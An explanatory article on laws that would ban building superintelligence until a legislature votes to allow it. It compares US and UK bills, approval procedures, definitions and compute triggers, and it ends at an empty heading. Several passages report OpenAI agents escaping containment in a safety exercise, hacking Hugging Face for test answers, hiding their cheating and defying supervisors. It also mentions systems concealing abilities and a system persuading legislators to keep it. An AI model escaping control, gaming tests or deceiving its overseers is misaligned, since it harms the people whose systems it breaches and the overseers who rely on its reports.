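# Requiring a vote of the legislature before superintelligence may be built

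## What is a legislative authorization vote on superintelligence?

Superintelligence, also called artificial superintelligence or ASI, is AI that exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks, including research, planning, persuasion and the design of further AI systems. A legislative authorization vote is a recorded vote by which a legislature permits a specified activity that is otherwise illegal. For superintelligence, a law would ban anyone from building it until a national parliament or congress voted to allow it.

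The idea is one possible answer to a question left open by the Statement on Superintelligence, a 30-word public letter released on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and until the work had "strong public buy-in" (O'Brien, 2025, *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*). They ranged from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, the conservative commentator, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to President Obama. Another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", because it only required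 adequate safety measures first.

Definitions of superintelligence differ, and the differences would matter in law because a company that wanted to avoid a vote would probably begin by arguing that its system fell outside the definition. The letter's preamble defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill unveiled in September 2026 by Sanders and Casar, two members of the US Congress, sets a lower bar. It covers any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. In a UK House of Lords debate in January 2026, Lord Tarassenko distinguished general systems from narrow ones (Hansard, 2026). AlphaFold, a narrow system, is already superhuman, but only at predicting how proteins fold.

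### Who would judge "public buy-in"?

The letter contains no answer to this. The institute published a US opinion poll alongside it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports that 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the present course of unregulated development. The poll has no legal force. It is decent evidence that Americans want to wait, but much weaker evidence about what they would accept once scientists agreed.

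Critics objected to the missing mechanism. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, records an exchange about it between Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, and Max Tegmark, the institute's president. Ball argued that any concrete version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign", because stopping development everywhere would take some form of global coordination that he thought worse than the problem. Tegmark replied that people were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that a child labour law is far easier to put into practice.

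Tegmark's point holds for the prohibition but less well for lifting it. A campaign can demand a ban and leave the details to others, but if nobody has the authority to declare that the public has agreed, the ban either becomes permanent or can be lifted whenever the government of the day likes.

A legislature could hold that authority, but so could a regulator, or the voters in a referendum. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, starts from the same letter but proposes a treaty, under which an executive council would govern the halt. The council's first members would be the United States and China.

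### Four arrangements, and what happens when a legislature stays silent

Suppose a company has the chips, the money and a design, and asks its government for permission to train a system it expects to be superintelligent. If the legislature does nothing, existing law determines whether the company may build the system.

If no law forbids building superintelligence, a company may lawfully build it without asking permission, and no legislator has to vote to allow it. The United States was roughly in this position in September 2026, when Congress had done little to rein in the industry, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

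Under a regulator's licence, the legislature acts once, by creating an agency and telling it what to check. Officials then grant or refuse each request, and further inaction by the legislature neither approves nor blocks it. The Sanders–Casar bill would treat advanced AI short of superintelligence this way. Firms would submit plans before development and, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), would need a new federal department's final approval before public release.

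The same bill would place a flat ban on superintelligence itself, and no official could grant a company an exception. The company would have to persuade the legislature to repeal the law, and the ban would stand until the legislature did so.

The last arrangement is a ban with a built-in authorization vote. Here too, building stays unlawful if the legislature does nothing, but the statute specifies in advance what authorization would require. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) is a bill that works this way, though it covers data centers rather than superintelligence as such. It would halt construction until Congress enacted laws meeting a list of conditions, including a law that expressly ended the moratorium.

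The legal difference between a flat ban and a ban with a built-in vote is smaller than it looks, because a legislature can repeal its own statutes. A later Congress could end the data center moratorium, for example, without meeting any of the listed conditions. The built-in vote adds a procedure. The statute can set the question, the evidence members must receive first, the deadline and the required majority. It can also make permission easier to obtain than repeal, if a short resolution replaces a full Act. Someone who thinks nobody should ever build superintelligence therefore has reason to prefer the flat ban.

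### The legal forms of a yes

Suppose the company's government supports the request and the legislature has reserved some say over it. That say can take five main forms. Two belong to the UK's system of secondary legislation, the rules that ministers make under powers in an Act of Parliament. Two others are American kinds of resolution.

| Form | What has to happen before the company may build | If the legislature does nothing |
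|---|---|---|
| Full statute | Both chambers pass a bill and the head of state assents | Building stays unlawful |
| Affirmative procedure (UK) | A minister lays draft regulations and both Houses vote for them | Building stays unlawful |
| Joint resolution of approval (US) | Both houses pass it and the President signs, or two-thirds of each house override a veto | Building stays unlawful |
| Negative procedure (UK) | A minister signs regulations and neither House votes them down in time | Building becomes lawful |
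| Joint resolution of disapproval (US) | The President submits the decision and a waiting period ends without the resolution becoming law | Building becomes lawful |

Only the first three are authorization votes, because the other two give the legislature a chance to object. The records of both countries show how much the two arrangements differ.

A full statute takes the longest to pass, but it gives legislators the most control. They can amend it, attach conditions to the company's permission, or add an expiry date.

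The affirmative procedure is quicker and blunter. Erskine May's *Parliamentary control and scrutiny*, the standard guide to UK parliamentary practice, says the instrument has no effect unless Parliament has expressly approved it. The company's request could still pass with very little scrutiny. The Institute for Government's *Secondary legislation* says the regulations usually go to a Commons committee of 16 to 18 members, most without expertise in the subject, who debate them for at most 90 minutes and often much less. The whole House then decides without further debate. Members can almost never amend the text. The Commons last refused to approve an affirmative instrument in 1978, and the Lords last did so in 2015.

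Two variants differ in when Parliament votes. Under the rarer "super-affirmative" procedure, it votes only after the minister has presented a proposal and committees have recommended changes. Under the "made affirmative" procedure, which ministers used for coronavirus lockdowns, the regulations take effect at once and usually lapse unless Parliament approves them within 28 or 40 days. That shortcut is tolerable for most subjects, but for superintelligence it could defeat the purpose of requiring a vote, because the company could start training before anyone had voted.

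Under the negative procedure, the minister signs the instrument and the company's permission stands unless either House annuls it, usually within 40 days. The government does not have to make time for a Commons debate. According to the Hansard Society's *End of session SI debate spree highlights shortcomings of scrutiny process*, MPs have rejected only six such instruments since 1946, the last of them in 1979. Around three-quarters of UK secondary legislation goes through this procedure, so a drafter might well choose it by default.

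American law offers a clearer comparison because one statute, the Atomic Energy Act, contains both rules. The Act governs agreements to share civilian nuclear technology with other countries, and the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2025) explains how Congress reviews them. An ordinary agreement may enter into force after a review period unless a joint resolution of disapproval becomes law during the last 60 days of that period, counted in days of session. Agreements that the President has exempted from any of the Act's nonproliferation requirements are riskier, so they face a stricter rule and may enter into force only if a joint resolution of approval becomes law during the same 60 days.

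The President's veto widens the gap between the two rules. A President who has just sent Congress an agreement will probably veto a resolution against it, as the Congressional Research Service (2008) pointed out about a proposed agreement with Russia. The agreement then takes effect unless Congress overrides the veto in time. If the company's request were handled the same way and every member voted, opponents under a disapproval rule would need 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators to override a veto, so the President and 34 senators could let the building go ahead. Under an approval rule, 218 representatives or 51 senators could stop it.

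In the United States, a binding authorization vote has to be a law of some kind, so Congress cannot leave the President out. For decades Congress wrote "legislative vetoes" into statutes, which let one house, both houses or even a committee block an executive decision without passing a new law. The Supreme Court ruled these unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), after the House of Representatives alone had reversed a decision not to deport Jagdish Chadha. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) explains the Court's reasoning that an act changing the legal rights of people outside Congress is legislation, which must pass both houses and go to the President. The Court valued the "opportunity for full study and debate in separate settings" that having two houses provides.

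The Atomic Energy Act also contains procedures that a superintelligence statute could borrow. If a legislature's silence counts as refusal, a few party leaders could block approval by never scheduling a vote. To prevent this, each house receives the resolution automatically under the Act, and a committee that has not reported it within 45 days loses control of it. The 60-day clock also does not start until Congress has any assessment of proliferation risk that the Act requires, according to the text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*. A similar clause could tie the vote to the letter's other condition, so that members could not vote on public consent before scientists had reported on safety. Without such a clause, a legislature could vote yes while the scientists still disagreed.

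### Why a legislature, and why perhaps not

The best argument for having a legislature decide is that it can make binding law. It can ban building superintelligence, punish violations with prison terms (up to 20 years in the Sanders–Casar bill) and later lift the ban. A poll or an expert panel can do none of these. Legislators' votes are also recorded, and voters can remove members whose choice they dislike.

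A statute would need careful drafting to secure the last two advantages. British committees typically agree that they have "considered" an instrument without a formal vote, so the statute would have to require a recorded one. Most affirmative instruments also need the approval of the House of Lords, whose members voters cannot remove.

There is some precedent for deciding early. In the Lords debate, Lord Hunt repeated a colleague's point about the Warnock committee, which proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos when scientists could keep them alive for only two days.

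There are serious doubts about such a vote. Voters choose their representatives on many issues at once, so it is not obvious that a majority of representatives can consent to a risk this large on the public's behalf. If the decision proves a mistake, voting them out at the next election may not undo any of the harm, so one simple majority may not be enough. Members may also not understand what they are voting on. Lord Tarassenko remarked that an intelligent speech on the subject in the four minutes allowed would take "a superhuman effort". The vote may come too late if a company builds superintelligence first or nobody can tell that building has begun. The British record also suggests that a government that wants approval will nearly always get it.

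One country's vote would not bind the others. Lord Markham told the House of Lords that a one-sided moratorium would restrict Britain while North Korea carried on. Scher and colleagues, who favour a halt, estimate that if only America paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If Congress approved superintelligence and the system escaped control, it would also endanger billions of people who have no vote in American elections.

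## What do the bills and campaigns of 2025 and 2026 ask legislatures to decide?

Since September 2025, lawmakers and campaigners in the United States and Britain have written several measures to restrict the most powerful AI systems. The measures differ most in how the restriction ends. Under one American bill, the restriction ends for a developer when it joins a testing programme. Under another, a new government department ends a pause by writing rules. A third bill leaves the decision to Congress. It comes closest of the three to an authorization vote, although it restricts the construction of data centers.

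### Testing without a pass mark

The oldest of these bills is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, which senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced on 29 September 2025. It applies to anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies an AI system whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The number of operations, or single arithmetic steps, is a common measure of the computing used to train a model.

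The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing programme. Every covered developer would have to join it and hand over code, training data and other material on request. A developer that refused could not release its system to anyone outside the company. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, or about $365 million a year, which the largest developers could probably afford.

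This ban does not apply to a developer that cooperates with the programme. Officials would test the system and give the developer a formal report on its risks, but the bill sets no pass mark and gives nobody the power to refuse release because of a bad result. If the tests showed that a system was hiding its abilities from its designers, the company could still sell it. The ban also covers only release, so a company that took part in the programme could train a superintelligence and run it on its own premises without breaking this law.

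Congress would keep two decisions for itself, and doing nothing would have opposite effects in the two cases. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the systems covered, but it would take effect only if a joint resolution approving it became law. This is a real approval rule, like the stricter one in the Atomic Energy Act, but it applies only to the definition. If Congress did nothing, the threshold would stay at 10²⁶ operations, even if that number no longer identified the dangerous systems. Congress would also decide whether to renew the programme after seven years. If it did nothing, the programme would end and developers would no longer be required to join it.

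Hawley and Blumenthal seem to have meant the bill as preparation for a larger decision. One of its stated purposes is to give Congress test results on which to base regulation. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, including recommendations on licensing, and would update it every year. The programme would also develop options, including nationalization, for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The bill would not require Congress to vote on the plan or the options, and a company could lawfully build superintelligence in the meantime.

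By June 2026, the bill had gone no further than its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a page on a bill-tracking site. Only one of the committee's 28 members had cosponsored it.

### A halt that only Congress can end

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act on 25 March 2026. It would stop construction of AI data centers, including projects already under way, and upgrades to existing ones. Its definition of an AI data center covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and any site that draws more than 20 megawatts and has the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware.

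The halt would last until Congress had passed one or more laws that met the bill's conditions, which the U.S. Senate text sets out in three groups:

- The federal government must review and approve AI products before release, to ensure among other things that they do not threaten "the future of humanity".
- The economic gains from AI must benefit workers, through policies that prevent job losses and share the companies' wealth with the public.
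- New data centers must not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They must create union jobs, and the communities they affect must have the power to reject them.

One of those laws must also expressly terminate the moratorium. This requirement brings the bill close to an authorization vote, because Congress has to pass a provision whose only subject is ending the moratorium. Without the requirement, a developer could argue in court that several laws, passed over some years for other reasons, had together met the conditions and that the moratorium had lapsed. No official can grant an exception, and if Congress never acts, construction stays unlawful. S. 2938 contains nothing comparable for the systems it covers.

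The resemblance is limited because the terminating provision could be one line in a thousand-page budget or defence bill, and members who voted for that bill might hardly have considered the question. A stricter statute would require a vote on a separate text.

The halt would also affect superintelligence only indirectly. Existing data centers could keep running, so a company that already had enough chips could go on training larger systems. Although the bill's findings quote the Statement on Superintelligence, none of the bill's conditions requires scientists to agree that superintelligence is controllable. Congress could satisfy every condition, from electricity bills to union wages, without debating whether anyone should build superintelligence.

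Enforcement is lighter than in the later bills. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the text contains no fines or prison terms.

Sanders defended the halt as a way to give a legislature that was not ready more time. Congress is "way behind where it should be" in understanding AI, he said in his Senate office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. He also told reporters he feared it was "totally unprepared" for changes already happening, according to Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. The bill leaves the decision to Congress, but the halt stays in place if Congress does nothing.

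Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, called the moratorium approach "idiocy" in late March because, he said, China would move faster. The bill partly addresses this objection: it would forbid the export of chips and computers for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. How much that would slow China depends on whether Chinese companies could make the hardware themselves or buy it from suppliers outside American control.

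Sanders introduced the bill in the U.S. Senate as S. 4214, and it went to the Commerce Committee, which already had S. 2938. By June 2026 the Senate had taken no further action on S. 4214.

### A permanent ban and a temporary pause

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act deals with superintelligence directly. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September 2026 and published the text on 23 September. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, gives their aim as stopping "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control".

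The bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI, which covers systems whose training took 10²⁵ operations or more, a tenth of the threshold in S. 2938. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

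Congress has no stated role in ending either restriction, at least in the summary that Sanders and Casar published. The ban would last until it was repealed, and the department alone would end the pause.

Congress would still have some indirect control over how long the pause lasted, because it decides how much money a department gets for staff and the Senate confirms cabinet secretaries. A majority that disliked AI could prolong the pause by underfunding the new department, and a majority that wanted a shorter pause could fund it quickly. But members would not vote on whether advanced AI should go ahead in either case.

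The boundary between the two restrictions gives officials another kind of power. A company with a charter might train a model that came close to human performance across many tasks. Because the bill has the department enforce the ban on superintelligence, the department would probably be the first to decide whether the model was banned or was still advanced AI, which it may permit. If it mistook a superintelligence for advanced AI and permitted it, it would in effect have authorized superintelligence without a vote.

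The penalties are the heaviest in the three American bills. Individuals would face prison terms, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

The sponsors' announcement cited a recent incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Casar complained that the most advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck", Common Dreams reported.

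Some people inside the industry also endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking only for himself. Scholz thought an "existential catastrophe" was the most likely outcome of the present course, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). These endorsements are evidence that the worry extends beyond politicians and campaigners, but they do not show how common it is among the companies' staff.

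The main objection was again the race with China. President Trump told the United Nations that week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme" to control AI. Casar acknowledged to reporters that some people, including some in the tech industry, opposed a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. He replied, according to Roll Call, that no other industry regulates itself through voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk.

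Casar's reply fairly answers companies that ask to police themselves. It does not address the point about China, since a country that regulates its own firms strictly can still fall behind a rival that does not. The bill addresses that point better by requiring the new department to work with the State Department towards international agreements to ban superintelligence.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, offered a milder criticism. His group shares the sponsors' fears, and he credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously, but he wanted "a more measured approach". Three weeks earlier he had called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping.

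The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it. Fortune considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. If Congress did pass it, Trump could veto it, and his remarks give little reason to think he would sign. Any of the three measures that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

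Other members of Congress prefer to supervise AI companies without banning anything. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has circulated a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Its opening title covers the governance of the most advanced AI and a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The draft defines terms such as "frontier AI framework", "critical safety incident" and "independent verification organization", according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. These are terms for inspection and reporting, which are usually used to check whether a company manages its risks acceptably.

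### The British draft and Sobel's bill

The most detailed British text is the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a 42-section draft by ControlAI, a campaign group that wants superintelligence banned. It would make it a crime to deploy or operate a superintelligent system, to develop one intentionally, or to act with reckless disregard for the risk of developing one. Individuals could go to prison for life, and organisations could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, with further daily fines if the offence continued. The court would also have to order the system destroyed unless it was needed as evidence.

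Under the draft, a developer charged with intentional development could not argue in defence that it had taken safety precautions or meant the work to produce benefits. A judge could consider its efforts to reduce the risk only when passing sentence. The draft is therefore stricter than the Statement on Superintelligence, because a company would be committing a crime even if every scientist in Britain agreed that its work was safe.

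The prohibition also covers "precursor accelerants," the draft's term for research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely. The first is automated AI research. A laboratory that had an AI system design and test its successors, without a person approving each material stage in advance, could face the same penalties as one that built superintelligence.

After the law passed, Parliament would vote only on details. A minister would need both Houses to approve regulations adding a dangerous skill or an accelerant to the lists. (The clause on accelerants cites the wrong subsection, but its aim is clear.) The minister would also need Parliament's approval to remove a supplier of computing power from the official register.

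Everything else falls under the negative procedure by default, including the regulations that set the precautions developers must take. The minister would first have to lay a written justification before Parliament, but there would be no vote unless members forced one. A later government could therefore loosen the precautions with very little scrutiny, though it could not change the ban this way.

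The draft has no clause for lifting the ban, so a government that wanted to allow superintelligence would need a new Act of Parliament. The ban also binds the Crown, so the government could not build superintelligence itself. Leaving the clause out arguably gives Parliament a stronger say than letting ministers end the ban by affirmative regulations, which get far less scrutiny than an Act. But the draft sets no test for when Parliament should consider lifting the ban and requires no evidence before it does.

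Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, brought a related bill into the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. His Artificial Superintelligence Bill would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems", as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. ControlAI's draft opens with the same words, apart from a comma. ControlAI also published a letter in support of Sobel's bill, so the two texts probably have a common origin. The shared wording shows a shared aim, but not whether Sobel would also adopt the draft's life sentences, its offence of automated AI research or its rules on which regulations need a vote.

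The letter, dated 11 September, came from more than 70 MPs and peers, roughly one in twenty members of the two Houses. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, Robin Butler, and ranged politically from John McDonnell on the Labour left to the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith. They asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

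That refusal matters more than the number of signatures because bills introduced under the Ten Minute Rule, as Sobel's was, rarely become law without the government's help. The rule lets a backbench MP make a short speech for a new law. The Commons set the second reading, the first debate on a bill's principle, for Friday 13 November. The House often runs out of time on such Fridays before it reaches the later bills on the list, and a single member can then stop a bill from going forward that day by calling out "object". A bill can fail this way without a vote, so its failure would be poor evidence of what most MPs think about superintelligence.

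Peers had already argued both sides in the Lords debate of 29 January 2026. Lord Hunt's example of the 14-day limit on embryo research supports legislating before a technology arrives, as both British texts would do. Lord Markham's warning about North Korea counts against both texts, because a British statute cannot stop work abroad. ControlAI's draft partly addresses his concern by requiring ministers to seek a worldwide ban.

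### Ban, licence or vote

| Measure | What ends the restriction | If the legislature does nothing more | What kind of measure it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 (US) | The developer joins the testing programme | The programme ends after seven years | A testing duty, weaker than a licence |
| Data Center Moratorium Act (US) | Congress passes laws that meet the conditions and expressly end the halt | Construction stays unlawful | An authorization vote, but on data centers |
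| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US), on superintelligence | Congress repeals the ban | Building stays unlawful | A ban |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US), on advanced AI | The new department is staffed and sets rules | The department decides | A pause, then a licence |
| ControlAI's draft (UK) | Parliament passes a new Act | Building stays unlawful | A ban |

Sobel's bill is also a ban, judging by its stated aim. So none of the measures that deal directly with superintelligence sets up a vote to permit it. Only the moratorium sets up a vote, and it deals with something else. A drafter could easily combine the prohibition in the Sanders–Casar bill with the moratorium's terminating provision. The result would be close to what the Statement on Superintelligence called for.

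Politics may explain why these sponsors did not write a conditional ban. Campaigners who never want superintelligence built prefer a flat ban, and a clause for lifting the ban would give companies something to lobby for. Politicians who see AI as a race want no ban at all. A conditional ban appeals mainly to people who would accept superintelligence one day if it were safe and the public agreed. Many signatories of the Statement presumably hold that view, but it is harder to campaign for than a simple yes or no.

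A treaty would have the legislature vote on entering a halt instead of on allowing superintelligence. Under the halt that Scher and colleagues propose, governments would limit the scale of training, track AI chips to check that others were complying, and leave today's safe applications alone. If the United States joined by formal treaty, two-thirds of the senators voting would have to consent. The treaty's own council would decide whether to relax the halt, so superintelligence could become lawful without another vote by any national legislature.

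## What would trigger the vote, and could a legislature act in time?

The legislature has to vote before superintelligence is built, so the statute needs a trigger, meaning an event after which a company must stop and wait for the vote. If the trigger comes too early, members will vote on a system nobody can yet describe, but if it comes too late, the system will already exist. None of the bills of 2025 and 2026 contains a trigger for a vote on superintelligence, but their definitions and thresholds show the options a drafter would have to choose between.

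### Three definitions of superintelligence

S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, has a demanding definition. Under the U.S. Senate text, an AI system is superintelligent only if it has all of these characteristics, or if someone could easily modify it to have them:

- It can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
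- It could potentially change or enhance its own functions in ways that might plausibly escape human control.

Officials would use this definition only to decide what to study and report to Congress. No duty or ban in the bill depends on it. A developer's duties depend on the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, which does not measure what the system can do.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would ban a system that meets either of two conditions. One concerns general ability, and its wording seems to have changed within three weeks. In their summary of 3 September 2026, Sanders and Casar covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Stan reports that the text they unveiled on 23 September covered a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. The earlier wording would ban a system exactly as good as people at everything,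 but the later wording would not.

A system could meet the Act's other condition, the ability to destroy or disempower humanity, without being generally intelligent. *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Ganglani, 2026) gives the example of a narrow model that can design a pathogen.

ControlAI's British draft defines a system as superintelligent if it can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition doesn't mention human intelligence. The draft is unclear about whether a system must be able to do this to all four institutions. If evading the police were enough, the definition might cover a very good hacking program.

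Besides accelerants such as automated AI research, the draft regulates two kinds of precursor, resources and skills. Resources are measurable inputs, starting with computing power, and large suppliers would have to record who uses them and for what. Skills are abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence: breaking into computer networks, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons.

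### Which models would the definitions cover now?

The strongest public models in December 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. All three very probably exceed the computing thresholds. Their developers do not publish training totals, but outsiders estimate that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the Ban Act's threshold and a fifth of the one in S. 2938.

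Whether any of these models is a superintelligence is harder to settle. Ganglani argued in October that no current model came close to meeting the Ban Act's definition, since the best ones still failed tasks that a competent intern could do. A month later, a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The same model can succeed at such a proof and fail at simple tasks, and the definition has no list of domains and no method for weighing one against the other. Ganglani's conclusion is probably still right for "most" tasks, but a prosecutor and a defence lawyer could each list tasks that supported their side.

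The British draft's main test probably excludes the three models too, because none of them could plausibly overpower the British state. Its precursor rules, however, cover specific skills, and the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face clearly had one of them. The agents also tried to hide their cheating while admitting to one another that they were defying their supervisors, according to Axios. Under the draft, a company could lawfully own a model with a listed skill, but deliberately making a material improvement in that skill would be a crime. Ordinary work at a leading laboratory, such as training a model to find security flaws, might break this rule.

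The Ban Act also includes precursors to superintelligence, but reports differ on how it treats them. Roll Call says Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive humans. Stan describes one of these characteristics, self-modification, as a warning sign. The difference matters because, if a capacity to deceive were enough for a ban, the Hugging Face episode suggests that some existing systems would already be illegal.

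| Test | Does it cover the strongest models of December 2026? | Who decides, after the company itself |
|---|---|---|
| S. 2938: more than 10²⁶ operations | Very probably | Department of Energy |
| S. 2938: superintelligence | Arguable, but without legal effect | Department of Energy, in its advice to Congress |
| Ban Act: 10²⁵ operations or more | Almost certainly | The new AI department |
| Ban Act: superintelligence | Probably not yet | The new AI department, then the courts |
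| ControlAI's draft: able to defeat the authorities | Probably not yet | The Home Secretary, then the courts |
| ControlAI's draft: precursor skills | Probably, at least for hacking | The Home Secretary, then the courts |

Legislators decide none of these questions, so a statute that reserved superintelligence for a vote would still depend on someone else's classification. The statute could reduce this dependence by requiring officials to publish each classification and allowing a fixed number of members, perhaps a fifth of either house, to demand a vote if they disagreed.

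### When should the company have to stop?

The start of training is an attractive trigger because no dangerous system exists yet and the company already knows roughly how much compute it plans to use. (The data center moratorium would apply even earlier, when construction starts.) But nobody can measure a model's abilities before training it, so the law has to use compute as a substitute, and that substitute may be getting less accurate. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic from August to October 2026 and found that the company's models were improving faster than before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. The same amount of training compute will therefore probably produce more capable systems each year.

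A low threshold would also produce too many votes. If every training run above 10²⁵ operations needed one, Congress would vote on routine product updates, and members would soon approve them without scrutiny. LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, recommends using computing thresholds as a first filter and capability tests to complement them. It also advises lawmakers to schedule reviews of their definitions and name a competent body to update them.

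A capability trigger is tied to what legislators care about, but somebody has to build the system before anyone can test it, and the test may come late or give an unclear answer. Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is an example. Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold by then. If that threshold had been the trigger for a vote, the legislature might have learned in November that it should have voted before July.

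The disagreement was also very narrow. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of its report gave a central estimate just below two and conceded that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. No test of an AI system is precise enough to tell 1.97 from 2 reliably, so if the trigger were an exact number, a developer would be tempted to report a result on whichever side suited it. A statute could address this by requiring the company to stop whenever a result is within the margin of error of the trigger.

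Internal use begins when a company first puts a system to work on its own projects. It matters because a laboratory may get the most from a powerful system by having it do AI research, long before selling it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) praises S. 2938 overall but criticises it for requiring no disclosure before training or internal use. The criticism seems fair, although the bill's wording is muddled. It counts someone who takes steps to start a training run as a developer, yet defines the systems it covers as ones already trained above the threshold. Officials could request information from a developer, but only if they already knew what to ask about.

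Internal use is also hard to separate from testing. The Hugging Face attack happened during a safety exercise, so a rule that allowed tests but banned other internal use would have permitted that exercise.

Public release is the easiest event to detect, and S. 2938 uses it as its trigger. But a vote on superintelligence at that point would come too late, because a system that can escape its developer's control may do so before the developer releases it.

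With any of the later triggers, a superintelligence could exist before anyone had classified it. A company might find after a training run that its model was much better than expected, and the legislature would then be voting on whether to keep a system it had never authorized. The company would already have spent its money and would have good reason to argue that destroying the model was a waste. The system itself might be unusually good at persuading legislators to keep it. ControlAI's draft partly prepares for accidents by giving developers who took prescribed precautions less reason to fear prosecution if they report one. A statute that requires a vote would also need an interim rule, for example that the company must shut the system down and secure all copies until the legislature votes.

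The most workable arrangement would probably start by requiring developers to notify officials before training any model that uses more than a set amount of computing power. The model would then be tested at intervals during training, and the legislature would have to vote if the results reached a level well short of superintelligence. Members would vote rarely, with some evidence, and before the dangerous system existed. The arrangement would fail if abilities jumped between two tests.

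### Is there time to pass the law?

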